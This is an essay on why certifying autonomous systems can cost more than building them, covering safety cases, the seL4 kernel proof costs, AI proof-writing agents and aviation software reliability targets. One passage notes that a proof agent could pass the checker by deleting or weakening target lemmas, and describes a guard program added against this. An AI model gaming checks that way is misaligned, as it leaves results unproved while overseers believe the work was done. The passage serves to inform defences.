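# The cost of building and of certifying autonomous systems

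## What certifying an autonomous system means, and why it can cost more than building one

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis and software agents that write and run code unattended. Engineers and regulators have often claimed that showing such a system to be safe takes far more effort than building it, and a 2010 US Air Force study made this claim about military systems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes an economic version of the argument. In its model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on the limited hours of qualified people. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. If that is right, the cost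 of approval limits how fast careful firms and states can use autonomous machines, and gives their less careful rivals a reason to skip approval.

Nobody can test the claim in that form, because "verify", "certify" and "cost" each have more than one meaning.

### The terms, and a robot that must stay off the road

Suppose a knee-high, wheeled robot that delivers parcels along pavements must never enter a road. Even this short rule needs work before it becomes a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Someone has to decide whether a driveway counts as a road, whether a street closed for a market does, and whether the robot has entered the road when one wheel hangs over the kerb.

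Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. NASA's systems engineering handbook ties the word to the "shall" statements in a product's requirements, each of which engineers must prove by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation means showing that the specification captures what people want in real use. The robot could pass verification but fail validation. If it never enters a road, it can't use a pedestrian crossing, so half the town gets no parcels. If it stops on a narrow pavement, it may force someone with a pushchair into the traffic while still obeying the rule.

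Certification is a formal judgement by an authority, here perhaps the town's transport department, that the evidence is good enough for a stated use. A certificate for dry pavements in daylight does not cover snow or the next town. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on workshops that brought together universities, industry and government, lists among its main findings that assurance depends on context and does not hold once and for all.

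In arms control, "verification" means checking whether a state keeps an agreement. Inspectors can confirm that a country has scrapped its banned missiles without learning whether the remaining ones are safe to handle, and a manufacturer can prove its drone's software correct without showing anything about its government's conduct. The term "treaty verification" distinguishes the arms control meaning from the engineering one.

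Many authorities want the evidence for certification presented as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt the practice formally, in 1965. In *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence asks for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Safety cases usually have the four elements that Bishop and Bloomfield distinguish in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (1998). A claim states a property of the system. Evidence supports the claim and may consist of facts, assumptions or smaller claims with their own support. An argument links the evidence to the claim, and an inference rule justifies that link.

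For the robot, the top claim might be that it stays off the road on the mapped pavements of one town in daylight. Three smaller claims could support it:

- The map places every road edge to within 10 centimetres. The support is the surveying firm's record of following its quality procedures, which Bishop and Bloomfield would class as a qualitative argument.
- The robot's estimate of its own position is wrong by more than 20 centimetres less than once in a stated number of hours. The support is test logs, so the argument is probabilistic.
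- The motor controller starts to brake 50 centimetres from any mapped edge and stops the robot within 15. A proof about a short program, together with braking measurements, supports this one, and the argument is deterministic.

The inference rule is to add the errors and the stopping distance, which come to 10 + 20 + 15 = 45 centimetres. This is less than 50, so the robot halts before the kerb. The word "never" in the specification becomes "less than once in a stated number of hours", because test logs cannot support anything stronger. The position estimate is the part of the case most likely to fail, since tall buildings can distort satellite signals in ways that did not occur on the test route. Bishop and Bloomfield recommend a second, independent argument for the same claim in such a situation. A kerb sensor that cuts the power without using the map would provide one.

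Researchers have started to build safety cases for AI models too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes templates with the same structure of claims, arguments and evidence. Some of the arguments rest on the model's inability to do the harm in question.

### Three readings of "costs more"

The claim that certification costs more than building can be about spending, confidence or the limits of known methods, and evidence for one of these readings often doesn't support the others.

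On the spending reading, people actually put more effort into verifying and certifying a system than into building it. This can be checked from a project's accounts using the cost ratio, which is the effort spent on verification and certification divided by the effort spent on building, usually in person-years (the work of one person for one year). Bishop and Bloomfield report the case of the computer-based protection system of the Darlington nuclear reactors in Canada. Assessing its software took around 50 person-years, "probably more" than developing it, and delayed the start of the reactor, which cost many millions of dollars in lost income. The software was small. Kelly, in *Parnas Tables*, a talk by a retired engineer of the plant's operator, counts 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 of Pascal across two independent shutdown systems. If the 50 person-years were spent on both systems,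 each person-year of assessment covered about 400 lines.

Darlington supports the spending reading, with some reservations. Bishop and Bloomfield give no figure for development, so the ratio of certification cost to development cost is only "probably" above one. Kelly notes that the plant was the first to leave the shutdown decision entirely to software, and some of the 50 person-years must have gone into working out how to assess such a system. The boundary between building and certifying also depends partly on bookkeeping. Bishop and Bloomfield warn that a safety case added after the system is finished is expensive and slow to produce, and they want engineers to write it alongside the design. A team that follows their advice will record much of its certification work as design work, which will lower its cost ratio even if the total amount of work stays the same.

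The confidence reading concerns what it would take to reach a stated level of confidence, whether or not anyone pays for it. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineering association IEEE, gives a typical target of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving on major highways in daylight. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving eight hours a day, would need almost three and a half years to cover a million hours, and even a million hours without an accident would be too few to establish the rate with much confidence. During that time, the public would be sharing the road with unverified vehicles. Topcu and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg dilemma, since regulators cannot allow deployment at scale without assurance that engineers can complete only through deployment at scale.

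In AI auditing, too, the cost of certification can't be estimated until someone specifies how much confidence is required. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for the companies that develop the most capable models. It estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level, $1 million or more at the next, and several million dollars a year at the two highest. The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to these estimates, and calculating the ratio of certification cost to building cost would also require the cost of the model.

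Low spending on certification is therefore not an argument against the confidence reading. A company that spends almost nothing on certification may have a system that is easy to certify, or no authority may have asked it to certify the system.

On the third reading, no known method reaches the required confidence at any price, so the cost ratio is undefined. Leahy and colleagues say that verifying the behaviour of systems with opaque AI components remains an unsolved problem, and Topcu and colleagues find it unclear how to set the specifications against which to certify an autonomous system. Catalini and colleagues' model includes a region for tasks that are cheap to automate and infeasible to verify, though this does not prove that real tasks fall into it.

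The three readings call for different remedies. If the problem is spending, a government can subsidise assessors or share their tools. If the confidence is attainable but expensive, it can accept a lower target or a longer wait. If there is no method, more money for assessment will not help, and the options are research, a narrower use for the system, or refusing to certify it. The cases that follow, from a small operating-system kernel to agreements between states, need to be considered under all three readings.

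### Checking one answer and certifying every behaviour

The claim seems to contradict the common experience that checking is easier than doing. Factoring is the standard example. A person with pencil and paper can find the two primes that multiply to 8,633 by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and will succeed at the twenty-fourth prime, 89. Confirming the answer "89 and 97" takes one multiplication. The difference grows enormously with the size of the numbers. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) gives the example of two primes of 1,000 digits each. Multiplying them takes a split second, but finding them from their product is practically impossible.

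Certifying a system means asserting that everything it might do is acceptable, whereas a demonstration shows only that something it does works. Multiplying two numbers is enough to confirm that their product is 8,633, but checking a thousand of a program's factorizations does not confirm that it will factor the next number correctly. Let *B* be the set of all behaviours that a system can produce in all the circumstances it may meet, and let *S* be the set that its specification allows. A certificate asserts that every behaviour in *B* lies in *S*. One counterexample refutes this assertion, and no finite list of successes proves it unless the list exhausts *B*.

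Exhausting *B* is rarely possible, even for modest machines. Lawford and Wassyng, writing about a later redesign of the Darlington software, describe a trip computer with 84 monitored inputs and note that testing cannot cover all the combinations. Even if each input could take only two values, there would be 2⁸⁴ combinations, about 2 × 10²⁵, and a tester running a billion per second would need some 600 million years.

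In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. The word "works" makes it easy to confuse the two kinds of statement here. A visit can confirm that the pages load for that person that day, but not that the site never leaks private photographs under some rare sequence of requests, which is a claim about all its behaviours. Wei also lists tasks in which checking takes longer than proposing. Anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it benefits people in general takes years.

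A similar problem arises when AI systems do the checking. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike grants that people would struggle to evaluate a whole code base written by a language model, because it may hide many subtle bugs. If a second model points out a suspected bug, though, a person can judge that one suggestion far more easily than they could have found the bug, just as a number's factors are easier to check than to find. This helps, but each confirmed bug is only one case, and a claim that no bugs are left covers every case. Repeatedly finding and fixing bugs improves the code without establishing that claim, so nobody can know from that process alone when to stop.

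Builders partly choose the cost asymmetry, the condition in which verifying and certifying a system takes much more effort than building it. It is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, while Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. But a reviewer doesn't have to accept every possible program. They can return any that has no obvious reason to stop, and the programmer can write a plainer one. Bishop and Bloomfield give much the same advice in their rules of thumb for keeping the cost of a safety case down: use a simple design, avoid novelty, and make sure that supporting evidence is within reach. Builders don't have this choice when no plainer design does the job. For example, nobody has written a short, readable program that recognises pedestrians well enough for use on a street.

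A formal proof combines the two kinds of statement. It is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification in every case the proof's assumptions cover. Checking the finished proof is mechanical, much like multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm the factors, but finding it takes human effort. So when certification by proof is expensive, the expense comes from producing the evidence, and "checking is easier than doing" still holds for the final check.

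### What autonomy adds

Darlington's shutdown software acts without waiting for a person, but its inputs are limited to 84 measured quantities. Leahy and colleagues would call it automation. Their example of automation is a factory robot that may work independently, even intelligently, but in surroundings so strictly controlled that its owners can predict everything it will do. They reserve "autonomy" for systems that make their own decisions in complex and unpredictable environments. High assessment costs therefore predate autonomy, and the Darlington case alone does not establish that autonomy raises them, though there are other reasons to expect that it does.

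Conventional safety analysis depends on engineers listing every hazard beforehand and on the list staying complete, which is unrealistic in an open environment. A robot on a pavement will meet roadworks, dogs, carnival floats and children trying to ride it. Leahy and colleagues write of "unknown unknowns", which designers cannot model because they do not know what to include, and add that an autonomous system may itself change its surroundings. Car engineers limit the problem by stating an operational design domain, the conditions of road, weather and time of day for which they designed the vehicle. Certification costs less because it covers only those conditions.

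The number of input states is also far larger than for anything at Darlington. Even a camera with only 32 by 32 pixels, each black or white, can produce 2¹⁰²⁴ different images, a number with 309 digits. Almost all of them are noise that the camera would never record on a street, but no one has a formula for telling which images it could record there.

Learned components have no readable specification. An engineer can find the rule about 50 centimetres in the robot's motor controller and argue about it. But the part that recognises a kerb in a camera image is a neural network, a large table of numbers that a computer has adjusted until the network gave the right answers on example pictures, and an engineer cannot find a line in it that defines a kerb. Topcu and colleagues expect that engineers may be able to prove properties of a control module while their evidence about a neural network for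 perception remains statistical. They say that combining such different guarantees into one for the whole system still needs research. The system's conduct is also hard to specify. Authorities expect a human driver or courier to act reasonably and have never had to write out what that involves. Someone must write it out for a machine, and Leahy and colleagues regard specifying "reasonable" behaviour as both critical and difficult.

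Finally, the system changes after approval. Lawford and Wassyng observe that without formal verification, even a relatively minor change to the Darlington software required another extensive and expensive round of testing and review. Autonomous systems change far more often, because developers update them and some keep learning in use. Topcu and colleagues conclude that provisional verification must replace the old sequence of designing, verifying and deploying, with engineers rechecking their assumptions for as long as the system runs. Leahy and colleagues imagine a system that updates its own verification, but note that someone would then have to verify the part that does so. A code change that takes an afternoon can require a much longer review, and each such change raises the cost of certification relative to the cost of building.

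If the authority refuses a certificate on these grounds, people can still use the system by checking each output before acting on it, but they then have to keep paying for the checks. Catalini and colleagues mainly have this recurring expense in mind. They point out that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. But a system that needs a person's approval for every action is no longer autonomous, and each check reduces the saving that made autonomy attractive.

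### The main methods

Assessors have a handful of methods, and most certificates rest on several of them. Testing involves running the system on chosen cases and comparing its behavior with the specification. Simulation uses a computer model of the real environment, which allows more trials and more dangerous ones, but the results are only as reliable as the model is accurate. Formal proof covers every case, provided its assumptions hold. Process standards prescribe how developers must work, including how they review and record it, on the reasoning that careful work leaves fewer faults. A safety case combines the evidence from these methods into a single argument about a particular system. Leahy and colleagues see the spread of safety cases as a move away from certifying systems by their compliance with general-purpose rules.

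A run-time monitor is a small, checked component that watches a complex one in operation and overrides it when it is about to break a safety rule, as the robot's kerb sensor does when it cuts the power. Engineers must verify the monitor thoroughly but can know less about the complex component, so monitors may be the cheapest way to certify systems with learned parts. They work best where stopping is always safe. Leahy and colleagues describe a monitor that detects when a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should. Engineers must still work out whether the vehicle should then brake earlier, keep to easier conditions or halt altogether, and Leahy and colleagues call finding and verifying the correct fallback "non-trivial".

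## The seL4 operating-system kernel and the cost of mathematical proof

Of these methods, formal proof gives the strongest evidence, and the developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel recorded what it cost them. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. It shares out memory, switches the processor between programs and passes messages between them. It can confine a faulty program, but any bug in the kernel itself can do arbitrary damage because nothing confines it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* how their group in Sydney kept seL4 to about 10,000 lines of code by moving whatever it could, including almost all device drivers, into ordinary programs. The group then proved the kernel correct.

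seL4 does not drive or fly anything, but autonomous machines can run on it. Because it stops programs on the same computer from interfering with one another, a short, verified run-time monitor could share a processor with a large, unverified controller. It is also a favourable case for proof. It has no learned components, and its designers avoided features that make proofs hard, such as letting most operations stop halfway to deal with an interruption.

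### How a refinement proof works

The group described the kernel at several levels of detail. The abstract specification states what each operation does but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the group generated it automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The C code is the version that people compile and run. For example, the abstract specification allows the scheduler, which chooses the processor's next task, to pick any task that is ready to run. The executable specification makes it search a set of queues in order of priority and take the first ready task. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

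A refinement proof shows that one level refines the level above it, meaning that the higher level allows everything the lower one can do. This is the claim that every behaviour in *B* lies in *S*, where the abstract specification supplies *S*. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. Because refinement carries through a chain, the C code also refines the abstract specification.

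A program that manages three luggage lockers illustrates what such a proof involves. Its abstract specification keeps a set *F* of free lockers. The operation *take* gives a customer any locker in *F* and removes it from the set, and *return* puts a locker back. The program itself keeps the free lockers in a list *L*. It hands out the first locker on the list and puts returned lockers at the front.

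The proof first defines the states *L* and *F* as matching if they contain the same lockers. It must then show that whenever the states match and the program takes a step, the specification allows a step that has the same visible result and leaves the states matching. Suppose that *L* is [3, 1, 2] and *F* is {1, 2, 3}. The program hands out locker 3 and keeps [1, 2]. The specification allows any free locker to be handed out, so it allows this step and keeps {1, 2}, which matches [1, 2].

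The argument fails if a locker appears on the list twice. With *L* = [1, 1, 2] and *F* = {1, 2}, the program hands out locker 1 and keeps [1, 2], while the specification keeps only {2}, so the next customer would also get locker 1. The proof therefore needs an invariant, a property that holds in every state the program can reach. Here, the invariant is that no locker appears twice in *L*. *Take* preserves it because removing an entry cannot create a duplicate, but *Return* can break it if a customer hands in locker 1 when it is already free. The programmer has to add a check to *Return* that the locker is in use, and then the proof holds for every possible sequence of customers.

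The seL4 proof has the same form, but with more than 150 invariants instead of one. Some are simple, such as the rule that links in a doubly linked list point back to the right entries. Others connect distant parts of memory, and the group needed several of these to show that an object can be deleted safely after a single quick test. People wrote the proof using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step. The proof makes no assumptions about the programs running on the kernel, so they may be buggy or malicious. It shows that, if its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never enters an endless loop and is not vulnerable to buffer overflow attacks.

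### What the proof cost

Klein and colleagues report that building seL4 took 2.2 person-years, including design, documentation, coding and testing. Proving it correct took 20.5 person-years. About 9 of these went into tools that other projects can reuse, such as a mathematical model of the C language and libraries of proved facts. Writing the two specifications took half a person-year, linking them to each other took 8, and linking the C code to the executable specification took 3. The group expects that a similar proof for a new kernel would take them 6 person-years. The proof therefore took about nine times as much work as building seL4, or about five times without the reusable tools, and the estimate for a new proof is a little under three times the work of building seL4.

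| Proof effort counted | Person-years | Cost ratio (divided by 2.2) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20.5 | 9.3 | What does the first proof of its kind cost? |
| Everything except reusable tools | 11.5 | 5.2 | What did the proof of this kernel cost, once the tools existed? |
| Estimate for a new kernel | 6 | 2.7 | What should an experienced team budget for the next one? |

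A regulator who wants proofs for a type of system that nobody has verified before should expect a ratio of about 9, because the tools will not exist. The ratio of 5 is the fairest for comparison with ordinary projects, which don't count the work of inventing their compilers. The ratio of 3 suits a manufacturer planning a second kernel, but it is a forecast by the people who developed the method, and a team without their experience may do worse. Klein and colleagues describe most of the figures behind the table as rough, conservative estimates.

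The ratios depend as much on the 2.2 person-years spent building seL4 as on the effort spent proving it. A standard formula for estimating software effort gives 4 person-years for a program like seL4, and another group reported about 6 for a comparable kernel called Pistachio. If seL4 had taken 6 person-years to build, the ratio of 9.3 would fall to 3.4 with no change in the proof. Klein and colleagues conclude that verified software takes only about twice as much effort as ordinary software, because they compare 8 person-years for building and proving a new kernel with the formula's 4 for building one conventionally.

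Building and proving seL4 cost $362 per line of code, of which building accounts for about $35. Klein and colleagues compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software at EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products. (They note that their earlier paper misprinted the figure as $10,000.) seL4 also has a formal link between its design and its code, which even the highest level, EAL7, does not require. The comparison suggests that proof can be the cheaper route to high assurance, though a rule of thumb is weak evidence, and the $362 excludes whatever an authority would spend on assessing the proof. seL4 supports the claim that verification costs more than building, but it does not show that the use of mathematical proof is the reason.

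The money also paid for bug fixes. Student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another type of processor had found 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof found another 144. The earlier step of linking the two specifications led to some 500 changes, about half of which corrected errors in the design or algorithms. Some errors were missing checks on user input, like the one in the locker program, and a surprising number were typing mistakes in code that the group had already tested fairly well. Many of the errors could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Comparing 144 with 16 is not quite fair to testing, since the student projects were not a systematic test campaign.

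Once the refinement proof existed, further proofs took much less work. The group proved integrity, which means that no program can alter data without authority to do so, for the short abstract specification, and the refinement proof extended the result to the C code. This took 7.4 person-months, and the group estimates that a direct proof on the C code would have taken about ten times as long. Confidentiality was harder, because a specification that leaves choices open can allow a program that leaks information. The locker specification lets the program hand out any free locker. A program could satisfy it and still reveal a secret by giving out locker 1 or locker 2 depending on what another customer had stored. Klein and colleagues first had to remove such choices from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs, which brought the total for confidentiality to 40.7 person-months.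 They believe a direct proof would have taken at least 20 person-years.

The total rises to about 29 person-years, or 13 times the effort of building the kernel, when it includes the security proofs, a proof for a faster message-passing routine, a check of the compiled program and a proof about how systems start up. The ratio rose because the group proved more about the kernel, so it is a poor measure of how efficient the verification was unless the proved properties are listed with it.

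### What the proof leaves out

Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware works as its manufacturer describes. They also assumed that the hand-written assembly code, the operations that manage the processor's cache, and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel are correct. They relied on ordinary testing for some of these parts. The proof applied to particular ARM processors running one task at a time. The version for Intel-type processors had no proof when they wrote.

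The first proof assumed that the compiler and linker, which turn C code into a program the processor can run, worked correctly. When the group replaced the compiler with a formally verified one, the verified kernel crashed because the instructions to the linker relied on behavior of the old compiler that the C standard does not guarantee. Klein and colleagues later removed most of this assumption by comparing the compiled program with the C code function by function.

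The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through which a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes, because the mathematical model of the kernel contains no clock. The proof also requires the system's builder to disable most interrupts and to prevent devices from writing directly to memory. An assessor can at least use these conditions to decide what to check, whereas a long record of successful tests does not list the assumptions behind it.

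No proof could show that the group specified the right kernel. Klein and colleagues accept that this question is partly outside mathematics, because people's idea of the right system is not formally defined. The security proofs partly address the problem, because people can judge whether they want "no program can alter another's data without authority" more easily than they can judge thousands of lines of specification. Such properties have been familiar for kernels for decades, but there is no equally well-established list for delivery robots.

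### How the effort grows with size and change

Many autonomous systems contain far more software than seL4, so how proof effort grows with program size matters at least as much as the ratios. One reason to expect proof effort to grow faster than the program is that every operation has to preserve every invariant. A program with 10 operations and 10 invariants needs 100 small proofs, and one with 20 of each needs 400. Good design makes many of these proofs trivial by separating the program's parts, since an operation that cannot reach a list cannot corrupt it. But a microkernel is hard to separate in this way, because its designers have removed everything except a core of closely connected functions.

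Changes to seL4 support this reasoning only in part. When the group added interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces, it altered 12% of the existing prototype and added another 37%. The proofs took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the effort spent on verification until then, so effort grew roughly in line with size. A later change to the way programs reply to messages touched less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. It broke assumptions on which many invariants depended, and the group had to prove some of those invariants again for the whole kernel.

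Small changes took less work. A local optimisation took a day to write and two or three days to verify, while a new operation that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Bug fixes, a common type of change, were no longer needed in the verified code. Klein and colleagues say they cannot give a general formula for the effort a change requires, and a handful of cases from one kernel is not enough to derive one.

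Attempts on other systems suggest a practical limit to what people could prove by hand. In the 1970s, a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent 5 person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished only a fifth of the proofs about its code. A later German project, Verisoft-XT, set out to prove the correctness of Microsoft's Hyper-V, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine, but gave up that aim and demonstrated its techniques on a small, idealised substitute. The third reading of "costs more" applies to programs beyond such a limit, since no known method is enough to prove them correct.

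### What AI has done to the cost

Language models can now do much of the work of finding proofs. The task suits them because an unreliable model wastes time and money but cannot make the proof checker accept a false theorem.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, tested this on seL4 itself. They trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, on explanations of existing seL4 proof steps and then gave it 660 theorems whose proofs they had kept out of the training data. It proved 341 of them, or 52%, with up to 256 attempts at each. The best earlier result on seL4 was 27%, from GPT-4 on a different selection of theorems. The successful proofs were short, averaging about two steps. For each theorem, Zhang and colleagues also gave the model the definitions and lemmas (intermediate results) that the human proof had used. On a subset of 105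 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this help and 24 without it, so a good part of its success depended on being given the relevant facts.

A larger model given more freedom did much better on another body of proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system built around Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.7, and tests it on Iris, a mathematical framework for proving that programs behave correctly when several of their parts run at once and share memory. A single lemma of this kind can take an expert hours or days. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris without human intervention, in about 380 hours of model time, an average of just over five minutes each. It succeeded at the first attempt on 79% of the lemmas and never needed more than 28 retries on the rest.

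Iris is public, so the model may have been trained on the original proofs. Kan and colleagues blocked access to the internet and to earlier versions of the files, and they report that, apart from trivial cases, the new proofs differ from the published ones. They also gave Aria 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, a different proof language, and it proved all of them. This is useful but incomplete evidence against memorization, because proofs of the corresponding results already existed in the original language.

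An agent that can edit the proof file may get it past the checker by deleting a target lemma or replacing it with a weaker one, which leaves the intended result unproved. To prevent this, Kan and colleagues added a separate program to Aria that confirms after each round that every target lemma is still there and unaltered. Anyone who relies on machine-written proofs must therefore check both that the checker accepted the file and that the file contains the right statements.

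Kan and colleagues did not run Aria on seL4, and their experiment yields no price per proof because they used a flat-rate subscription. Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, estimate that proving seL4's goals with an existing AI tool would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, based on the tool's average cost of $12.60 per problem across several benchmarks. The lower figure covers the about 70,000 separate proof goals in the verification of seL4. The higher figure covers about 140,000 over its whole history, because people had to revise statements and prove them again.

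The human proof cost about $2.8 million, estimated by multiplying Klein and colleagues' price per line by the 8,700 lines of C that Zhang and colleagues count, then taking the 90% that went on proof. The AI estimate is lower, but it depends heavily on the price per goal. Xu and colleagues report that the $12.60 tool solves 54% of a set of university mathematics competition problems, whereas a stronger tool solves 99% of them at $68 each. At $68, the 70,000 goals would cost about $4.8 million, though most goals in a program proof are probably far easier than a competition problem. The estimate is therefore a rough order of magnitude. It may also go out of date quickly, since the tool that Xu and colleagues introduce already costs between a fifth and a half as much as a rival made by Amazon, on problems that both can solve.

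In the most recent of these studies, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) observe that most goals in a program proof are routine, while a few are both difficult and decisive. Their system sends easy goals to a conventional search program that doesn't use a language model, and reserves expensive reasoning for the rest. It cut costs by up to 31% compared with the strongest competitor. It solved every problem in some collections of single functions, but only 60.5% of the tasks in Vero, a benchmark drawn from whole code repositories.

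Two of the collections come close to having AI write both the program and the proof. They contained specifications but no programs, so Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol write the programs, then checked each one by hand against its specification before any prover started. Checking by hand is feasible for single functions, but for a program the size of a kernel it would bring back much of the human labour that the proof was supposed to replace.

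### The part of the work that remains

In all these main tests, Kan and colleagues removed the proof of each lemma but left its statement, the surrounding definitions and the other lemmas in place. For the locker program, this would mean telling the model that no locker may occur twice in the list and asking it only to prove that *take* and *return* preserve this. Someone else would already have recognised that this invariant was needed. The way people divide a proof into lemmas also helps the model. In the Lean test, which split the same mathematics into smaller pieces, Aria's success rate at the first attempt was 90%, against 76% for the corresponding original lemmas.

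The accounts of seL4 give some idea of how much work this left out. Linking the two specifications took 8 person-years, and 80% of that, about 6.4 person-years, went into establishing invariants. That is more than half of the effort specific to seL4. Yao and colleagues also name finding the right invariant as one of the few steps that decide whether a proof succeeds. But "establishing" covers both thinking of an invariant and proving that every operation preserves it, and Klein and colleagues do not separate the two. AI can evidently do much of the proving, but tests with ready-made statements cannot measure how well it finds the invariants for a large new program.

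Writing the specifications took only half a person-year, but this figure is too low for two reasons. First, the Haskell prototype settled most of the design and supplied the text of the executable specification, but the 2 person-years it took are counted as building. Second, the proof linking the abstract specification to the executable one led to some 300 changes to the abstract specification, so part of the effort of getting the specification right is counted as proof.

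These figures give a rough estimate of the work left for people if AI did all the routine proving for a kernel like seL4. If AI could also find the invariants, people would still have to write the specifications, which would take about half a person-year, or a quarter of the cost of building. If people had to do all the work on invariants as well, they would need about 7 person-years, and the cost ratio would still be about 3. This wide range leaves out the price of computing and assumes that building still takes 2.2 person-years, although AI writes programs too. If the cost of building fell faster than the cost of specifying, the ratio could rise even as the total cost of a verified kernel fell.

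Kan and colleagues describe having AI write specifications as a natural next step. This would save labour but weaken the evidence unless someone checked the specifications independently. If one model writes both the program and its specification and makes the same error about the task in each, the program will match the specification and the proof checker will accept the mistake.

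## Airliner flight software and the limits of testing

Few programs have a proof like seL4's. Most developers of safety-critical software depend heavily on testing. On a fly-by-wire airliner, computers carry the pilot's commands to the wings and tail and can override some of the pilot's mistakes. A fault in these computers could bring the aircraft down, so regulators require such failures to be far rarer than any test can confirm.

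### One failure in a billion hours

The target applies to catastrophic failure conditions, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill the people on board. Each one must be "extremely improbable", which Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, interprets as an average of no more than one occurrence per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

The limit of one per billion flight hours comes from accident rates in the 1970s. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were roughly four accidents per million flight hours worldwide, and about a tenth of them involved aircraft systems. To improve on that rate of four system-related accidents per 10 million hours, the authorities aimed for less than one. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each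 is allowed a hundredth of that total, or one per billion hours.

The tenth and the 100 are round assumptions, but the resulting target is not unreasonably strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system just meeting the target still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

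To see how much testing the target would take, suppose that software fails at a constant average rate of *p* per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is then e^(−*pt*). Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), derive this form from a program that receives a steady stream of inputs and has the same small chance of failing on each. A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out a rate of *p* or worse. If the rate really were *p*, luck alone would produce such a clean run with probability e^(−*pt*). The tester therefore keeps going until this probability has fallen to α, the risk of error that they are willing to accept:

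e^(−*pt*) = α, which gives *t* = ln(1/α)/*p*.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so the required time is three divided by the failure rate. A rate of one failure in a billion hours therefore requires 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years. The highway target that Leahy and colleagues give requires 3 million hours without an accident, or about ten years for the fleet of 100 driverless vehicles.

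### Ways to shorten the test

Simulation can run faster than real time, but this helps only with some systems. Butler and Finelli consider a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight and assume that each test input takes a tenth of a second. The expected test time is then 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day in service, but 1.1 million years for flight controls, which receive at least ten a second. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster and cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The confidence such a test gives then depends on whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct.

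Another idea is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as testers find and fix faults. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. The curve reaches the aviation target after 23 fixes, but the last of those faults would take an average of 340,000 years to appear.

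Debugging slows down because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, its testers had run it for 22 times its estimated average time between failures, and by 130 failures the multiple had risen to 70. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure would show that it had not.

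Littlewood and Strigini also calculate the chance that software that has run without failure will continue to do so. On their assumptions, if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of at least *t* more is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and only a 9% chance of another 10,000. The observer would need to have seen about a billion failure-free hours to put the risk of failure in the next hour at one in a billion.

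The formula changes if the observer starts with good reason to trust the software, for instance because the same company has used the same methods successfully before. But the record of a method is usually short. If it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the method will fail next time. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones.

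### Several programs and a vote

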